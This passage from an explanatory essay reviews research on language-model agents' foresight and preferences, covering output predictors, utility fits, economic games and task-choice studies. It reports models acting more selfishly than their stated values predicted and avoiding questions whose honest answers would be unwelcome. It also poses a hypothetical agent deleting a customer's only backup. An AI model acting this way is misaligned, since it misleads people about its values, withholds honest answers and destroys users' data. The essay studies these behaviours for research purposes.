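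Ko and colleagues then gave the predictions to an agent working on the 17 tasks, all from past machine-learning competitions. At each step, the agent wrote four candidate programs, and a fixed procedure used their predicted outputs to choose or create one to run. Without predictions, the agent ranked on average at the 45th percentile in the competitions. The five procedures tried raised that average to between the 47th and the 52nd. The smallest gain could be due to chance. The largest, 6.7 points with a standard error of 2.5, came from a procedure that favoured high predicted scores but gave a bonus to uncertain predictions.

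In another comparison, the agent started from the same 150 unfinished attempts and combined several programs into a new one, either with or without seeing their predicted outputs. The results averaged the 21st percentile with the predictions and the 14th without them.

The agent can also skip a real run when the predictor is confident, which cut running time by 30 to 40% with about equally good results. The agent always runs a program that has a new best predicted score, so it never submits one based on a prediction alone. This protects against the optimizer's curse.

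Ordinary code called the predictor for every candidate, determined how to use the results, and controlled when to stop simulating and run a candidate. Qian and colleagues found that models make such decisions very poorly on their own. Current language models can therefore benefit from foresight in at least some settings where a program manages it for them.

### Do their preferences fit a utility function?

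The researchers supplied the goal in these experiments, but Mazeika and colleagues asked in *Utility Engineering* whether language models also have values of their own. They found that a single utility function fitted the stated preferences of more capable models better, and concluded that coherent value systems emerge without anyone designing them.

This result is informative because the researchers fixed the outcomes in advance, and a model with circular preferences would have failed the test. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated this kind of test on seven newer models, using choices about religions, animals, countries and policies. The researchers fitted utilities to some of each model's choices and used them to predict the rest. The predictions were right 94.4% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing, and at least 88.9% of the time for every combination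 of model and topic.

These choices show that a model ranks outcomes consistently, but an agent facing uncertainty also needs to know how much better one outcome is than another.

Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models how much a person would pay for various things. If a model answers that someone would pay $30 for a lamp and $20 for a clock, it should also answer that she would pay $10 to exchange the clock for the lamp. If it answers $15 instead, no single utility function fits all three answers, even though all three rank the lamp above the clock. Ford and colleagues conclude that one utility function can't faithfully summarise the models' answers. The questions were about another person's preferences, so this doesn't refute the claim that models have coherent preferences of their own. But it shows that a model can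 be inconsistent about amounts, which a test of rankings wouldn't detect.

### From stated preferences to actions

A model could rank outcomes consistently in a questionnaire but not act on that ranking. An early study, *Alignment Revisited* (2025), compared the principles that models stated with the principles that fit their choices in specific situations. It covered only three models, with a limited set of handwritten prompts. The researchers left one of them, Claude, out of the main comparison because its neutral answers gave no consistent stated preference.

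*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* used the fitted rankings in experiments on behaviour. It found that the models' preferences predicted their answers to further questions very well, but could fail to motivate their behaviour.

Economic games give a more precise comparison. Suppose two players can each keep a coin or put it in a shared pot. A coin in the pot grows to 1.5 and the players split it, so the contributor gets 0.75 back and the other player gets 0.75. A player who values the other's money at a fraction $w$ of its own should contribute if

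$$0.75 + 0.75w > 1, \quad\text{or}\quad w > \tfrac{1}{3}$$

If a model's answers imply that $w$ is 0.5, it should contribute the coin. If it keeps the coin, its answers overstated its generosity.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted each model's preferences to its answers and used those preferences to predict its choices in the final round of several games. No later round could affect those choices, so the models' planning horizons didn't matter. Across all the models and games, the models earned more money for themselves than their answers predicted. Outcomes for the environment were often worse than predicted. The answers had some connection to values, but they were biased predictors of what the models would do when their own payoff was at stake.

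Researchers can avoid this problem by studying choices that have consequences for the model. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models choose between tasks and then do the ones they chose. The models tended to avoid tedious work. They also avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome, and preferred tasks whose ideal answers resembled what they write when free to write anything. More capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences, many of which the training objectives didn't explain.

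This is better evidence of stable dispositions in models than a questionnaire is, but it doesn't show that models choose by predicted results. A model might avoid a tedious task because it foresees a thousand dull steps, or because training has made it less likely to pick tasks described that way. The rats with long training kept pressing the lever out of a similar habit.

In the experiments on prediction, the researchers supply the goal, while in those on preferences, the question usually states the outcomes, so the model has nothing to predict. A devaluation test could examine prediction and preference together. Suppose an agent has often used a command to clear temporary files. It then reads, in an unrelated document from an engineer, that one customer's only backup is now stored among those files. Later, the engineer asks it to free up space. To avoid the command for the right reason,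 the agent has to predict that the command would delete the backup and value the backup more than the space.

If an agent runs a command that deletes a backup, an engineer can ask it separately what the command would delete and whether losing the backup would be acceptable. A wrong answer to the first question suggests that the agent failed to predict the result, while a wrong answer to the second suggests a problem with its values. If it answers both correctly, it had the knowledge it needed but didn't use it when deciding to run the command.
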